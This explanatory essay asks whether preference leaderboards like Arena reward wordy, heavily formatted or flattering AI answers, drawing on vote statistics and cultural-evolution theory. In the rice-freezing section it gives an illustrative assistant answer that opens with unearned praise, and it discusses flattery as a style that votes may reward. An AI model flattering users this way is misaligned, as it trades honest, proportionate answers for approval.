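# Do preference leaderboards select for the style of AI assistants?

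## How people's votes rank and train AI assistants

A preference leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models, computed from people's choices between pairs of answers. The best known is Arena, a website where anyone can ask two unnamed AI assistants a question and vote for the better reply. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, then Arena.

An ordinary benchmark scores a model's answers against a key. This works for arithmetic and multiple choice, but much less well for a request to soften an email or explain a tax form. People can vote for one of two answers without a key, but the vote doesn't record their reasons. They may have chosen an answer because it was correct, because it was easier to follow, or only because it looked as if more work had gone into it.

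A high rank from such votes is good publicity for an assistant's developer, and developers also train assistants on large numbers of similar judgements. If people vote for a certain style of answer, developers have two reasons to build assistants that answer that way.

### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle, and its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains how one works. A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation with the same pair or vote for one of them. A visitor who cannot choose can call a tie or judge that neither answer is good enough. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws a new pair for the next prompt.

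Hiding the models' names matters because a famous name could sway the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the official rankings. People can also use the site to compare two models they pick by name, but those votes don't count.

Voters are unpaid and write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, which a hired rater working through a list may not. But they may not be able to judge well whether they got it. Someone who asks which of two medicines is safer, for example, probably can't tell which of two confident answers is right. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) offer some reassurance in *Chatbot Arena*, reporting good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of expert raters. Although this agreement shows that the votes are not noise, it doesn't show which features of the answers influenced either group.

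### From votes to scores

A raw win rate would be misleading, because a model that met only weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the probability that A wins a battle between them is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

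The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favour of the stronger model, or about 91 wins in 100. For a gap of 100 points, the odds are 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to 1, which gives a win probability of about 64% (1.78/2.78). Even with a lead this clear, the stronger model loses more than a third of the time. The table published with LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update from the Berkeley research group that ran the site, shows a gap of about this size between OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, with 1,217 points, and Anthropic's Claude-2.1, with 1,118.

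A computer finds the scores by searching for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. This lets the site compare models that have never been paired in a battle. Suppose A beats B in 64% of their battles, and B beats C in 64% of theirs. Each gap is then about 100 points, so A scores 200 points above C, and the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C. The method assumes that a single number can sum up each model. If C tended to beat A, no set of scores could reproduce all three results. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change no prediction, so the scores only rank models relative to one another and don't measure how good their answers are in absolute terms.

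Before adopting this method, the site used the Elo system from chess, as described in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that announced the project. Elo uses the same curve but adjusts the ratings after every game, so recent games count more. That suits chess players, who improve or decline over time. Most AI models stay fixed once released, and the site has a complete record of battles, so LMSYS switched to fitting all the votes at once, regardless of order. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The new method also gave better estimates of uncertainty, with wider margins for newly added models that had few votes.

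Margins of error matter at the top of the table, where the differences are small. On November 22, 2026, Arena listed 427 models in its text ranking, based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493. That 34-point gap gives the leader about a 55% chance of beating the fifteenth model. This figure assumes answers of similar length and formatting, because Arena now adjusts its text scores for such features, a correction known as style control. Arena also shows the range of ranks that the margins of error allow for each model, and treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap.

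By the same arithmetic, a small bias in voting could greatly affect a model's rank. If two models are equally good but one has a habit that wins it 55 votes in 100 instead of 50, it would score about 35 points higher on a leaderboard that doesn't correct for that habit. That is as large as the current gap between first place and fifteenth.

Arena has had to correct for biases in its own voting data. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started to count the resulting votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model so that neither advantage would count towards an AI model's estimated strength. Neither bias concerns style, but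 both show that votes can depend on something other than the quality of an answer.

### From votes to training

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After this stage, it can continue almost any passage, but it isn't yet a reliable assistant and may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, usually followed by preference tuning, which trains the model to produce the kind of answers that people, or a stand-in for them, prefer.

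Developers commonly train assistants on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Zhang, in *LMArena*, a 2025 profile of the company for investors, describes as a standard technique. The developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and records which one a person preferred. Since no one can read and judge the millions of answers that training requires, the developer uses the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and its training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The usual formula is Bradley-Terry again, applied to individual answers instead of whole models. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer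 methods skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs.

A developer can also use preferences without training on them, by building several variants of a model and releasing the one people like best.

Ranking, training and choosing among variants affect assistants in different ways. Ranking compares finished models without changing them. Training shifts a model towards whatever the preferred answers had in common. Choosing among variants doesn't change them, but it determines which one the public will use and perhaps which one the next generation will build on. A leaderboard can therefore influence style only through how developers respond to it. If developers ignored their rank, a bias in the votes would make the leaderboard misleading but wouldn't affect the assistants.

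Arena publishes the ranking. According to its *How It Works*, it also shares some of its users' feedback with developers to help them build better models, and since March 2024 it has tested models before their release, often under codenames. Developers have many other sources of preference data. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that it competes for the same money as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply developers with human judgements for training. This makes it harder to attribute a change in style to the leaderboard, because a developer that had never looked at Arena could still train its assistant on the preferences of hired raters and end up with a similar style.

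### From research project to company

The first leaderboard, in May 2023, ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes from a single week. Vicuna, a small open model that the organisers had trained, ranked first. By December the site had collected more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models. In a 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues described it as one of the most referenced leaderboards, widely cited by leading developers.

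The project became a company in April 2025, founded by Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had also co-founded the data company Databricks. The company, then called LMArena, announced $100 million in seed funding the following month and promised to remain neutral and open to everyone. That September it began selling detailed analyses of model performance to AI developers and other businesses. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that annualized revenue from this service had reached $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. Much of Arena's income thus comes from the companies whose models it ranks. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that the company raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

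The Next Web found that developers "from OpenAI to Anthropic to Google" routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch a model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a score of 1,483 for its Grok 4.1 Thinking model, a figure that LLM Stats' *LMArena Text Leaderboard* lists as self-reported. The model joined the text ranking in November 2025 and ranked sixtieth a year later. This suggests that a rank loses its value quickly and that developers must often compete for a new one.

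At least one developer has gone beyond advertising and customized a model to suit people's preferences. In April 2025 the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that an experimental version of its Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced the statement on his blog. One case doesn't establish that the practice is general.

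In 2025 LMArena, which counts the votes, made a broader claim about its influence. It told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models, which models they release and what they try to improve. The company sells evaluations, so it has an interest in saying this, and it gave no examples.

### The same advice in two styles

Suppose someone asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. One assistant might answer:

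> Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it within an hour or two of cooking, and reheat it until it is steaming all the way through.

Another might answer:

> What a smart question! Planning ahead like this is exactly what good home cooks do.
>
> **Short answer:** yes, you can freeze cooked rice.
>
> - **Cool it quickly.** Spread the rice on a tray so that the steam escapes.
> - **Freeze it promptly.** Aim for an hour or two after cooking.
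> - **Reheat it fully.** It should be steaming all the way through.
>
> Freezing is a wonderful way to cut waste and save time on busy evenings!

Both answers give the same core advice, but the longer one differs in three style traits, which are measurable features of how an answer is presented. It has more elaboration (extra explanation and detail) and more formatting (bold text and bullet points). It also opens with flattery, meaning unearned praise or warmth towards the user, by calling an ordinary question smart.

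Some of this may be padding, but the tip about the tray is useful, and a cook with wet hands may find the bullet points easier to follow than a sentence. The friendly opening may please some people who know they have done nothing clever. A voter who picks the longer answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But if enough voters pick it, and developers train on votes like theirs and compete for rank on a leaderboard that counts them, later assistants may write that way whether or not the question calls for it.

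Has competition for people's preferences made successive AI assistants wordier, more heavily formatted and more flattering than they would otherwise have become? Assistants might also have changed for reasons unrelated to votes, such as harder tasks or a developer's own taste.

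## What it would mean for a leaderboard to select for style

A style can become common among AI assistants even if no leaderboard selected for it. Several developers may pick up the same habit by chance, or each may have its own reason for wanting it. If a leaderboard selects for long answers, some models did better in the votes because their answers were long, and later models resemble them because of that success. Cultural evolution is the study of how words, songs, tools and customs change as people learn them from one another. Researchers in the field have spent about fifty years trying to distinguish selection from other kinds of change that look just like it.

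### Variation, inheritance and unequal copying

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman (1981), in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, borrowed mutation, selection and random drift from biology to build a mathematical theory of how traits spread by learning. Selection in this broad sense doesn't need genes. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the usual conditions: the items in a population must vary, new items must resemble the ones they came from, and some items must leave more successors than others.

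AI models easily meet the first condition. The assistants available at any moment differ in the length, formatting and warmth of their responses, and so may the unreleased variants a developer is choosing between.

Inheritance is harder to pin down because a model can come to resemble earlier models by several routes. New models learn from public text, which now includes answers that older assistants wrote. A developer may build a new model on its previous one, or reuse a reward model or the votes behind it, which preserves an older idea of a good answer. It may also train on a rival's answers, or its staff may read them and imitate their look. These routes roughly match the ones Feldman described in a Stanford News interview, *Q&A with Stanford's Marcus Feldman on the extension of biology through culture*. He and Cavalli-Sforza had distinguished learning from parents, which produces slow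 change, from learning from peers and from older people such as teachers. A developer's previous model is something like a parent, a rival's current model is like a peer, and the older assistants whose answers are on the web are like teachers and other elders.

Of the conditions for selection, the one a leaderboard could supply is unequal copying, in which some models are copied more than others. Biologists call the number of successors an individual leaves its fitness. An AI model's fitness is different from its vote count, since a model that led the ranking for a month but influenced no later models would have a fitness of zero.

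### Working out how much is selection

Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, published an equation that divides the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. In a common modern notation it reads

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a model's trait, such as the average length of its answers, and w is the number of successors it has. A bar marks an average over all the models. On the left, Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if models with more of the trait have more successors. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a model and its successors, and E averages w × Δz over all the models.

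Suppose three equally common models write answers of 300, 500 and 700 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) and leave 1, 2 and 3 successors. The mean length is 500 tokens and the mean number of successors is 2. To find the covariance, multiply each model's distance from the mean length by its distance from the mean number of successors, and average the results:

[(−200 × −1) + (0 × 0) + (200 × 1)] / 3 = 133

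If successors write exactly as their predecessors did, the last term is zero, and dividing 133 by 2 gives a rise of 67 tokens. We can check this by counting directly. One successor writes 300 tokens, two write 500 and three write 700, so the average is 567, up from 500. The average rises because the wordiest model has the most successors, even though no line of models has changed its style.

Now suppose that every successor also writes 20 tokens more than the model it came from. The last term becomes (1 × 20 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 20) / 3, or 40, and dividing by 2 gives an extra 20 tokens, for a new mean of 587. The mean would have risen by those 20 tokens even if all three models had left the same number of successors, so they count as transmission, not selection. *Price's equation made clear* describes transmission as an umbrella term for everything that isn't selection, so calling a change transmission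 doesn't identify its cause.

The extra 20 tokens could come from people's preferences. Suppose a model writes 400-token and 600-token answers equally often, and preference tuning leads it to write the longer ones 60% of the time. Its average rises from 500 to 520 tokens. This is selection if we count answers, because training made the longer ones more frequent, but it is a change in transmission if we count models. A leaderboard ranks whole models, while preference tuning works on answers, so anyone who says that votes select for length should specify whether they are counting models or answers.

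Selection doesn't always involve copying. Price gives the example of a course that students with high IQs are more likely to pass. His equation gives the difference in average IQ between those who enter and those who finish, even if nobody's IQ has changed. In the same way, a developer that tests several variants and discards the terse ones raises the average response length of those that remain.

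The equation can't show why the 700-token model left the most successors. It may have done so because it was the best at mathematics, and developers may have copied its length along with everything else. The covariance would still be 133. The claim that votes selected *for* length requires evidence that length itself helped the model win.

### The same trend from different causes

A steady trend is weak evidence of selection, as Nettle (2020) shows in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the generation before, and tracked how unpredictable their songs were. Songs grew simpler in all three of his simulations, and the three curves look almost identical, but the causes differed. In the first, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose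 their teachers at random, so there was no selection, but they forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, elaborate singers had more prestige and more pupils, so selection favoured complexity, but the pupils' forgetting outweighed it.

Average response lengths for assistants could mislead an observer in the same way. If the numbers in the earlier example were reversed, so that the 300-token model left three successors and the 700-token model left one, selection would pull the mean down to 433 tokens. But if every successor also added 100 tokens, perhaps because users had started asking harder questions, the mean would still rise to 533. Someone who saw only the averages might well conclude that voters were rewarding length, even though the shorter models had been doing better.

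Sperber and others think that much of culture resembles Nettle's second simulation. People seldom copy exactly what they hear. They rebuild it, and because they tend to do so in similar ways, their versions converge. Claidière and colleagues call this cultural attraction. They imagine a community with two pronunciations of "data", one Latin-sounding and one English-sounding. Both are equally good at reproducing themselves, but people who hear the Latin version often switch to the English one, while the reverse hardly ever happens. The English version starts at 0.1% of utterances and settles at 86%. Claidière and colleagues treat selection as the special case of attraction in which a form spreads mostly by reproducing itself, and they think the useful question is how much of the attraction selection accounts for.

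Language models seem to have attractors of their own. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on for 50 rounds. When a model always chose its likeliest wording, the chain usually fell into a loop within a few steps. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", while another settled on different phrases. Random sampling kept the wording varied for longer. The experiment shows that a model's own habits can pull text towards a fixed form, but it involved no voting and no retraining between rounds, so it is very different from a change of style across product generations.

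In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) distinguish two further forces that describe AI developers fairly well. In guided variation, learners change what they have learned to serve a purpose, as when engineers who find bullet points easy to read train their next model to use them. In biased transmission, learners are choosy about what or whom they copy. They may copy people with prestige, a bias that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists among the common ones. A developer that imitates whichever model leads Arena is doing much the same, and may pick up habits that had nothing to do with the leader's success. Only biased transmission counts as selection in the sense used here, because it leads to some models being copied more than others.

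### How much could be chance?

A trait drifts when it becomes more or less common through random copying, with no preference for the trait. Biologists usually describe drift with the Wright-Fisher model. For example, there might be ten AI models, two of which open their answers with a compliment. Ten new models replace them, and each copies the opening habit of one old model picked at random. On average, two of the new models will open with a compliment, but there is an 11% chance that none will (0.8^10) and a 12% chance that four or more will. If this repeats for long enough, all ten models will end up with the same habit, and there is a 20% chance that it will be the compliment.

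These swings are larger in smaller populations. If half the models have a trait, the typical swing in one generation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / N), which is about 16 percentage points for ten models and 1.6 for a thousand. In *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) add selection to the model by multiplying the odds of copying a form by e^s, where s is the strength of selection. If s is 0.5, which they treat as strong, a trait that half the models have should rise to about 62% in one generation. That rise of about 12 points is smaller than the typical random swing in a population of ten.

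Linguists face this problem whenever one word replaces another. Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, an early version of a paper that *Nature* published in 2017 with Newberry as first author, took a method from genetics called the frequency increment test. It looks at how much a form's share changes from one period to the next. Under drift these changes should average zero, and they should be larger when the periods are further apart or the two forms are about equally common. The test therefore rescales each change:

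rescaled change = (new share − old share) / √(2 × old share × (1 − old share) × time elapsed)

If the rescaled changes average too far from zero, drift alone is an unlikely explanation.

Ahern and colleagues applied the test to 36 verbs with two past-tense forms in American texts from 1810 to 2009. They could reject drift for six verbs, and in four of those the irregular form was gaining on the regular one, as with "snuck" and "sneaked". They could not reject drift for "spilled" and "burned", which earlier researchers had described as replacing "spilt" and "burnt". They also showed that when the data are grouped into periods, drift alone can produce the S-shaped curve that linguists had often accepted as a sign of selection.

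Other linguists found the test fragile. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, reran it with the years grouped in different ways. About five verbs usually came out as selected, much as before, but they weren't always the same verbs. "Sneak" came out as selected under almost every grouping that put similar numbers of words in each period, but under none that used periods of equal length. The test can also miss obvious cases, such as a form that people first adopt and then abandon. Guerrero Montero and colleagues compared it with a newer method on the same verbs and found 27.8% of the older test's results unreliable because the data violated one of its assumptions. The newer method doesn't need that assumption, but its results also changed with the grouping.

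A test of this kind would be hard to apply to AI assistants. The original verb series had only 6 to 13 points each, and preference leaderboards only go back to 2023. Even a clear result would not identify the cause, because the s that Guerrero Montero and colleagues estimate includes every systematic push on a form, whatever its source. The test would detect selection as readily among Nettle's forgetful singers as among those who preferred simple songs. Ruling out drift would show that something pushed assistants towards longer answers, but not whether votes did.

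### When models learn from models

AI differs from verbs in that its output becomes part of the material it learns from. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) works out the mathematics of this loop for a simple kind of model that predicts each word from the few words before it.

Riis's first theorem covers the case where nobody filters what gets published. For single words, the process is Wright-Fisher drift. A rare word's expected share stays the same from round to round, but its actual share changes at random. If new text replaces all the old text, a word that is missing from one batch never returns. A word with share p has a (1 − p)^M chance of being absent from a batch of M words, so a word that makes up one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 10,000.

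The second theorem lets models look several words ahead and compares two rules for publishing. Under the first, models publish everything they generate, and the text settles into a state where looking ahead no longer helps, because a model with a short memory can reproduce all its patterns. The second rule is a filter that rewards text for quality, correctness or novelty. Patterns that a short memory can't produce survive this filter if its standard requires them and it scores text by degrees instead of with a sharp cut-off. The effect of a filter thus depends on what it rewards. Votes on Arena may work like a quality filter if people mostly vote for correct answers. If they mostly vote for a familiar look, the result may be closer to what Riis expects in open-ended prose, where filters can reinforce existing tastes.

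Under the third theorem, a later model that learns to predict public text will reproduce that text's word probabilities, or come as close as its design allows. Riis doesn't claim that large language models obey the equations for simple models, but both share the training goal that this result relies on. The result gives a style another way to spread without the leaderboard, since any new model can inherit bullets from a web full of bulleted answers. A trait could keep spreading this way after voters stopped favouring it, or even if they never had.

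Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested such a loop on real language models in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They treat model collapse, the gradual decay of models trained on their own output, as a case of iterated learning, in which each learner learns from what the previous one produced. Earlier theory predicts that such a chain drifts towards whatever the learners were already inclined to produce. Nettle points out that a plain chain involves no selection, because every learner has exactly one successor.

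Guo and colleagues ran two models through ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They scored how systematically the form of sentences matched their meaning. With no filter, the score climbed to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The score also rose and fell when they started from artificially regular text, so the early rise wasn't just the result of the models removing irregularities from the data.

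They then repeated the experiment with two filters. One kept the 70% of passages that a larger model judged to convey their content best, and the other kept 70% at random. Only the quality filter sustained the score. Since both filters discarded the same amount, the difference must come from what the quality filter favoured, which clearly demonstrates selection. The experiment didn't measure length or flattery, and its models were small and learned only from machine-written text after the first round. Still, ideal evidence about real assistants would make the same kind of comparison, between the same line of models with and without the filter. Nobody can rerun the past few years without Arena, so the case for selection in real assistants has to rest on less direct comparisons.

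### Where the comparison breaks down

Evolutionary models assume large populations, but only a few developers build leading assistants, so one manager's dislike of bullet points could change the style of a large share of the market. Having so few developers weakens statistical tests, but it also makes the reasons for a change easier to study. Companies leave documents, statements and sometimes explanations of what they did, whereas a historian of verbs can't ask nineteenth-century speakers why they said "snuck".

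Developers also plan ahead, whereas biological mutations arise without regard to what would be useful. A developer that expects voters to like detailed answers can build a wordier model before anyone has voted on it. No terse model has lost out, so in the Price equation the change falls under transmission, yet it wouldn't have happened without the votes. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, makes a related argument about the Tukanoan people of Amazonia, who have an elaborate method for making poisonous manioc safe to eat. He argues that copying can't explain where the method came from without people's own judgement and their taste for fermented food, although writers on cultural evolution often cite manioc as proof that blind copying can produce clever techniques. Changes that developers make through foresight should count as effects of competition on assistants' style, though they aren't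 selection in the strict sense. Evidence for them would come more from records of what developers intended than from records of which models won.

Generations also overlap, because old models stay in service beside new ones and companies update models without renaming them. This is the least serious difficulty, since Price notes that his equation also works for overlapping generations. Mixed parentage is worse. A new model may draw on its predecessor, several years of preference data, rivals' answers and web text from dozens of assistants. Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's warning that with too many parents, "there are no parents at all", because nobody can then count successors. It is hard to see how anyone could fill in w for a real assistant. The equation still helps separate claims that people tend to conflate, but it can't be used to calculate how many tokens Arena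 has added to the average answer.

### What must be shown

For the claim to hold for a trait such as length, formatting or flattery, the evidence has to show that:

1. people vote for answers with more of the trait, beyond what the answers' other merits explain;
2. developers more often release, build on or imitate models that win votes, or train on similar preferences;
3. later models keep the trait or gain more of it as a result;
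4. the trait has become more common across generations, by more than chance would produce among so few developers;
5. other causes, such as harder tasks or developers' own taste, don't account for the whole change;
6. some of the effect comes from competition on the leaderboard, and not only from preference data that developers would have collected anyway.

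## How much votes reward length and formatting

Longer answers win more votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a report on the preference leaderboard the company runs in its own chat app, gives raw win rates of 67% for answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals and 20% for answers 2,000 tokens shorter. Some votes were ties.

These figures don't show that voters like length. Google's Gemini 2.5 models wrote the longest answers on that leaderboard. If they were also the most accurate, people who cared only about accuracy would still have picked many long answers. To find out whether votes reward length, we need to compare long and short answers from equally strong models or, better, long and short answers with the same content.

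### Giving style its own coefficients

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method that most later work follows. It measures style by an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Models write this formatting in Markdown, which chat windows display as formatted text.

For each trait, the method takes the difference between the two answers as a proportion of their total. For length, this is

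relative difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS divides the difference in length between answers A and B by their combined length. If A has 520 tokens and B has 500, the result is 0.02. If A has 40 and B has 20, it is 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens both times, but a reader would hardly notice it in the first pair and could easily notice it in the second. LMSYS then normalises the result by dividing it by its standard deviation, or typical spread, across all battles. If that spread is 0.3, one unit of the normalised difference means that one answer is nearly twice as long as the other (1.3/0.7).

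The normalised differences go into the Bradley-Terry model beside the models' strengths:

ln(odds that A beats B) = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, each z is the normalised difference in one trait, and each γ is that trait's style coefficient. Maximum likelihood estimation fits the strengths and coefficients together.

The model strengths in the regression absorb any steady difference between models. If one model always wrote twice as much as its rivals, the regression couldn't distinguish its length from its ability. The length coefficient therefore comes from battles in which a model wrote more or less than it usually does against similar opponents. If models win more often when they write more than usual, the coefficient is positive. The fitted strengths then estimate how each model would do against rivals whose answers matched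 its own in length and formatting. Arena calls this adjustment style control.

### Arena's results

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, far larger than those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold (0.019). Multiplying a coefficient by 400/ln(10), or about 174, converts it to leaderboard points. One unit of extra length was worth about 43 points, which gives a model a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival. One unit of lists was worth about 5 points, one of headers about 4, and one of bold about 3.

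The formatting coefficients are small partly because the regression also controls for length, and long answers tend to contain more formatting. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists, 0.056 for bold and 0.044 for headers. Much of the apparent preference for lists could equally have been a preference for the long answers that contain them.

Style control changed the ranking noticeably. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to eleventh, and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from sixth to eighteenth. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. Adjusting for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini down two places, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it down five, which suggests that its formatting differed from other models' more than its length did.

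Voters' tastes don't seem to have shifted much since. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, based on votes from April to July 2025, found the style coefficients fairly stable over time. If so, a developer who learned from one year's votes that voters favor longer answers could expect the same preference when releasing the next model.

The length coefficient varies between leaderboards. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, estimated it at 0.141, and compared this with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, 0.27 for a version with images and 0.33 for a version in which models search the web. These coefficients correspond to about 24 to 57 points per unit. SciArena rewrites every answer into a standard layout before anyone votes, which may have weakened the link between length and winning. Its subject may also attract voters who read differently.

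### The French votes

The French government runs an arena called Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 of its non-tied French-language battles, involving 116 models. They measured only the text a voter could see when voting, because about 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

Besides formatting and length, the analysis covered several features of the language. One was vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch, averaged over the answer. The table gives the change in a model's odds of winning when its answer has one standard deviation more of a trait than its rival's. All the estimates control for which models are being compared.

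| Trait | Measured alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

If two models are otherwise equal, 19% better odds give one a 54% chance of winning, and 11% better odds give it just under 53%. The final column uses the 127,092 battles for which every measure was available. The estimate for lists in that column is too close to zero to count as an effect.

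Bold text remains clearly associated with winning in every column, whereas the estimate for lists nearly disappears. Vocabulary variety, which LMSYS hadn't measured, has the largest estimate in the joint model. It is almost uncorrelated with length, and its estimate stayed positive when the researchers excluded capitalised words, so the association doesn't come only from answers that mention more names. It may still reflect how specific an answer is, since a precise answer needs more technical terms.

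The 8.3% for length probably understates its role. The joint model also includes a cruder measure of vocabulary, the number of different words divided by the total. This ratio falls automatically as a text grows, so its estimated effect probably includes some of the effect of length.

Extra length also mattered much more when the answers were short. Among answers below the median length, one standard deviation more length went with 44.6% better odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among answers above it. This would make sense if voters respond to proportional differences in length, as LMSYS's formula assumes. It also suggests that added length brings diminishing returns. An extra 300 tokens may win votes for a 200-token answer but do little for a 1,500-token one.

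Formatting mattered less in longer conversations. In the model with only formatting, bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after one prompt, and 7.4% higher odds when they had sent at least two. In the joint model, these figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text helps people find the main points when they have little other information, and matters less once they have seen how each model handles a correction. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

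The association with bold text also depended on the task. It was strong for advice (+38.9%) and explanations (+26.7%), while the estimate for translations was negative, with a margin of error that included zero. Code blocks were associated with better odds of winning on coding requests and worse odds on writing requests. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted the prompts with simple keyword rules, which left about a third unclassified. Still, they suggest that voters like formatting where it is useful rather than on every task.

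### Large changes in rank from small effects

Adjusting for all the measured traits moved 36 of the 116 models in the French ranking by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On July 27, 2026, turning on the Compar:IA public leaderboard's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

Yet these traits added little to predictions of individual votes. With formatting included, the regression correctly predicted the winner in 63.5% of battles, and adding length and language raised that to 64.2%. Adjusting for formatting changed which model was expected to win in only 5.3% of battles. The ranks moved so much because many models have nearly equal scores.

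The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the more accurate one, even when a well-known model rises to the top. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks that don't use people's preferences. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. If formatting misled voters about which models were more capable, removing its effect should have brought the French ranking closer to the benchmarks.

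Adjusting the ranking for formatting lowered its correlation with all seven benchmarks, and adjusting for everything lowered it with six. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the main comparison, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. With GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figures were 0.753, 0.741 and 0.664.

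None of the differences between the raw and formatting-adjusted rankings was statistically clear, and the benchmarks covered only 10 to 38 of the models. GPT-5.3 wasn't in the main comparison. The benchmarks also mostly test science, mathematics and coding, so they may not measure the clarity that people want from a chat. The result therefore doesn't show that the adjustment makes the ranking worse, but it also doesn't support the idea that style control reveals a model's true ability.

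### Results on different scales

Scale AI also included style in a Bradley-Terry model, using the difference in token count between the two responses. On this measure, the gap between 600 and 100 tokens is the same as the gap between 3,500 and 3,000, but on LMSYS's measure the first gap is about nine times as large as the second.

Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for formatting moved OpenAI's o3, which often answered in plain text, from ninth to fifth. The report also found that voters favoured answers that took longer to load, and suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason before answering are slower and did better on the hardest prompts, so adjusting for loading time may also hide some real differences in quality.

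Liu (2026) tested how well style alone could predict the winner of a battle. He kept about 98,000 usable battles from the Arena votes of April to July 2025 and used 11 measures of style, such as word count, bold text and number of paragraphs. Given a random win and a random loss, his model gave the win a higher predicted chance of winning 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the best predictor, and bullet points had a slightly negative coefficient.

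Liu then looked at match-ups between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points. Predictions based on style still scored 58.5%, while predictions based on which models were competing scored only 53%. He concludes that Arena has become "a beauty pageant" at the top of the leaderboard, and that style has predictive power independent of a model's quality.

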